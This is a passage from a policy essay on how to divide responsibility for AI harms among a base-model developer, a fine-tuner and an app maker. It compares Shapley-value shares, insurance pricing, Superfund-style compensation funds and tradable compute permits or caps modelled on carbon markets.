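None of these formulas helps collect money from a firm in a country that won't enforce the judgment. For a lawsuit over one product, the weighted Shapley value seems best, because it assigns responsibility by cause and fault, and courts already reason in a similar way. It is much too demanding for a regulator that has to supervise thousands of models before anything has gone wrong.

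### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Unlike carbon emissions, AI risk has no agreed unit that covers a wrong dose, a biased hiring decision and a cyberattack. The obvious choice is money, with insurers setting the price. For a €10 million loss, fair premiums for the combinations in App's case would be €100,000 for Base alone, €300,000 for Base and Tuner, €200,000 for Base and App, and €1 million for all three. The Shapley calculation would need only these four premiums, but many insurers are currently excluding AI from their policies.

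Records of past incidents would help insurers, but the existing records are poor. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so any reported total is a minimum. Other figures can overstate the harm. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Some of those people would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many the chatbot harmed.

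Regulators already use training compute as a rough proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that outsiders can verify it and that it indicates a developer's resources, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

Training compute may work as a first filter, but it would be a bad way to divide responsibility. Dividing App's 100 units in proportion to training compute would give Base 79, Tuner 21 and App none. If Tuner had only removed the refusals, its share would round to zero.

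Risks also don't add up as emissions do. If 11 developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing the same irreversible disaster, the chances would sum to 110%, but the real chance would be about 69%. Expected losses in euros can be added if the harms are separate. Within one product, the firms' contributions aren't independent, and Hilbert notes that each layer of an AI system shapes the ones after it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns against comparing Shapley-based values across different cases. A regulator therefore couldn't simply add Base's 4.5 points to its shares in a thousand other products and treat the total like a country's emissions.

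Intent matters for AI in a way it doesn't for carbon. Suppose a criminal uses App's product in an attack that needed the work of all three firms. The ordinary Shapley value absurdly ignores intent and gives the criminal and each firm a quarter of the responsibility. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a related flaw, in which whoever contributes most to a joint task may get the most blame.

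Hilbert would instead grade responsibility by how specific each party's intention was and what it could foresee. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses the die but not the side that comes up, so it is responsible for the kinds of harm that the design made foreseeable. This method deals sensibly with the criminal, whose intention was very specific, but it doesn't produce percentages. Hilbert lists the division of shares among many firms as a gap in the law.

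The hardest objection concerns risk that no firm creates alone. Blycha and colleagues suggest that whoever controls a layer of an AI system could be liable when that layer fails. In App's case, this would assign Base the 1 point it causes alone, but 6 of the 10 points arise from the three firms' combined work and may involve no failed layer. Friedenberg and Halpern recall a 1968 argument by the philosopher Cooper that a group's responsibility may be indivisible, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. If Cooper is right, splitting the 6 points equally is a convention. Courts need conventions and could reasonably start with an equal split, but Base shouldn't treat its 2-point share of them as a measured fact.

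### Funds for harms that nobody can divide

Under some laws, victims can be paid before anyone works out exact shares of responsibility, and Hilbert suggests three American models for AI. Under the Superfund law on toxic waste, a polluter that says it owes less has to prove it. A tax on every dose funds the vaccine injury program, and about 60% of the program's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators have to pay into a common insurance pool.

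The Superfund approach would suit App's chain best, because Base and Tuner hold the evidence that would show their shares. A tax on each use of a model would be easier to collect and would pay patients faster, but a flat tax gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one. For that reason, Hilbert seems right to see such funds as an addition to liability for fault.

### Permits for compute

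Carbon markets have inspired direct proposals for AI. In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which gives the author's views, not the Forum's. Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. The regulator could auction the permits and use the money to pay for audits and testing in countries that lack them.

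Christoph argues that compute is easier to measure than capabilities, since cloud companies already meter it. He also points out that the EU's carbon market recovered after regulators initially issued too many permits and the price crashed. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, although the scheme wasn't the only cause.

He acknowledges that permits have limits. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and permits would be only one safeguard alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Regulators would have to decide which training runs count as high-stakes, stop developers from splitting up their work to stay below the threshold, and avoid turning monitoring into surveillance of private research.

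The supply chain adds a difficulty that Christoph doesn't discuss. If good safeguards halved Base's requirement, it would need permits for 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10^25. But if Base released the weights, Tuner could remove those safeguards with far too little compute to need a permit under any workable threshold, and Base would still keep its discount. The discount should therefore depend on whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning, or be smaller for released weights.

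Requiring a permit for every unit of compute, however small the job, would make splitting easier to prevent. Three fine-tuners would then need as many permits as one firm doing the same work. Cloud companies could hand in the permits for their customers, which would spare small firms the paperwork and turn the system into an extraction-based scheme.

A stricter alternative is a fixed limit that nobody can pay to exceed. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. The case for a ban is strongest where the harm would be irreversible. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies may treat a tax as the price of doing business and a moral licence to carry on, or restructure to pay less, though it also says that carefully designed taxes could help with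 some harms. The same warning applies to tradable permits, but a cap on the number of permits would still limit the total.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have a different aim. They want to save energy and help small companies compete, so they would cap the power companies use to run models and leave training alone. Each company would get free allowances according to

allowances = compute used × benchmark power per unit of compute × adjustment factor

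An efficient company would have allowances left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less compute when it can buy and sell allowances at a positive price. But their proof assumes the company's allowance is fixed, while their formula gives larger allowances to companies that have used more compute. A company that expects this has a reason to use more compute now, so the scheme rewards efficiency but doesn't firmly cap total compute use.

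They make the allowances free because they expect that charging for them would drive companies abroad, which they call "AI leakage". The EU gave steelmakers free permits for the same reason. A government could avoid much of this leakage by requiring allowances for every service sold to its residents, wherever the servers are, because companies could then escape the cost only by giving up those customers.
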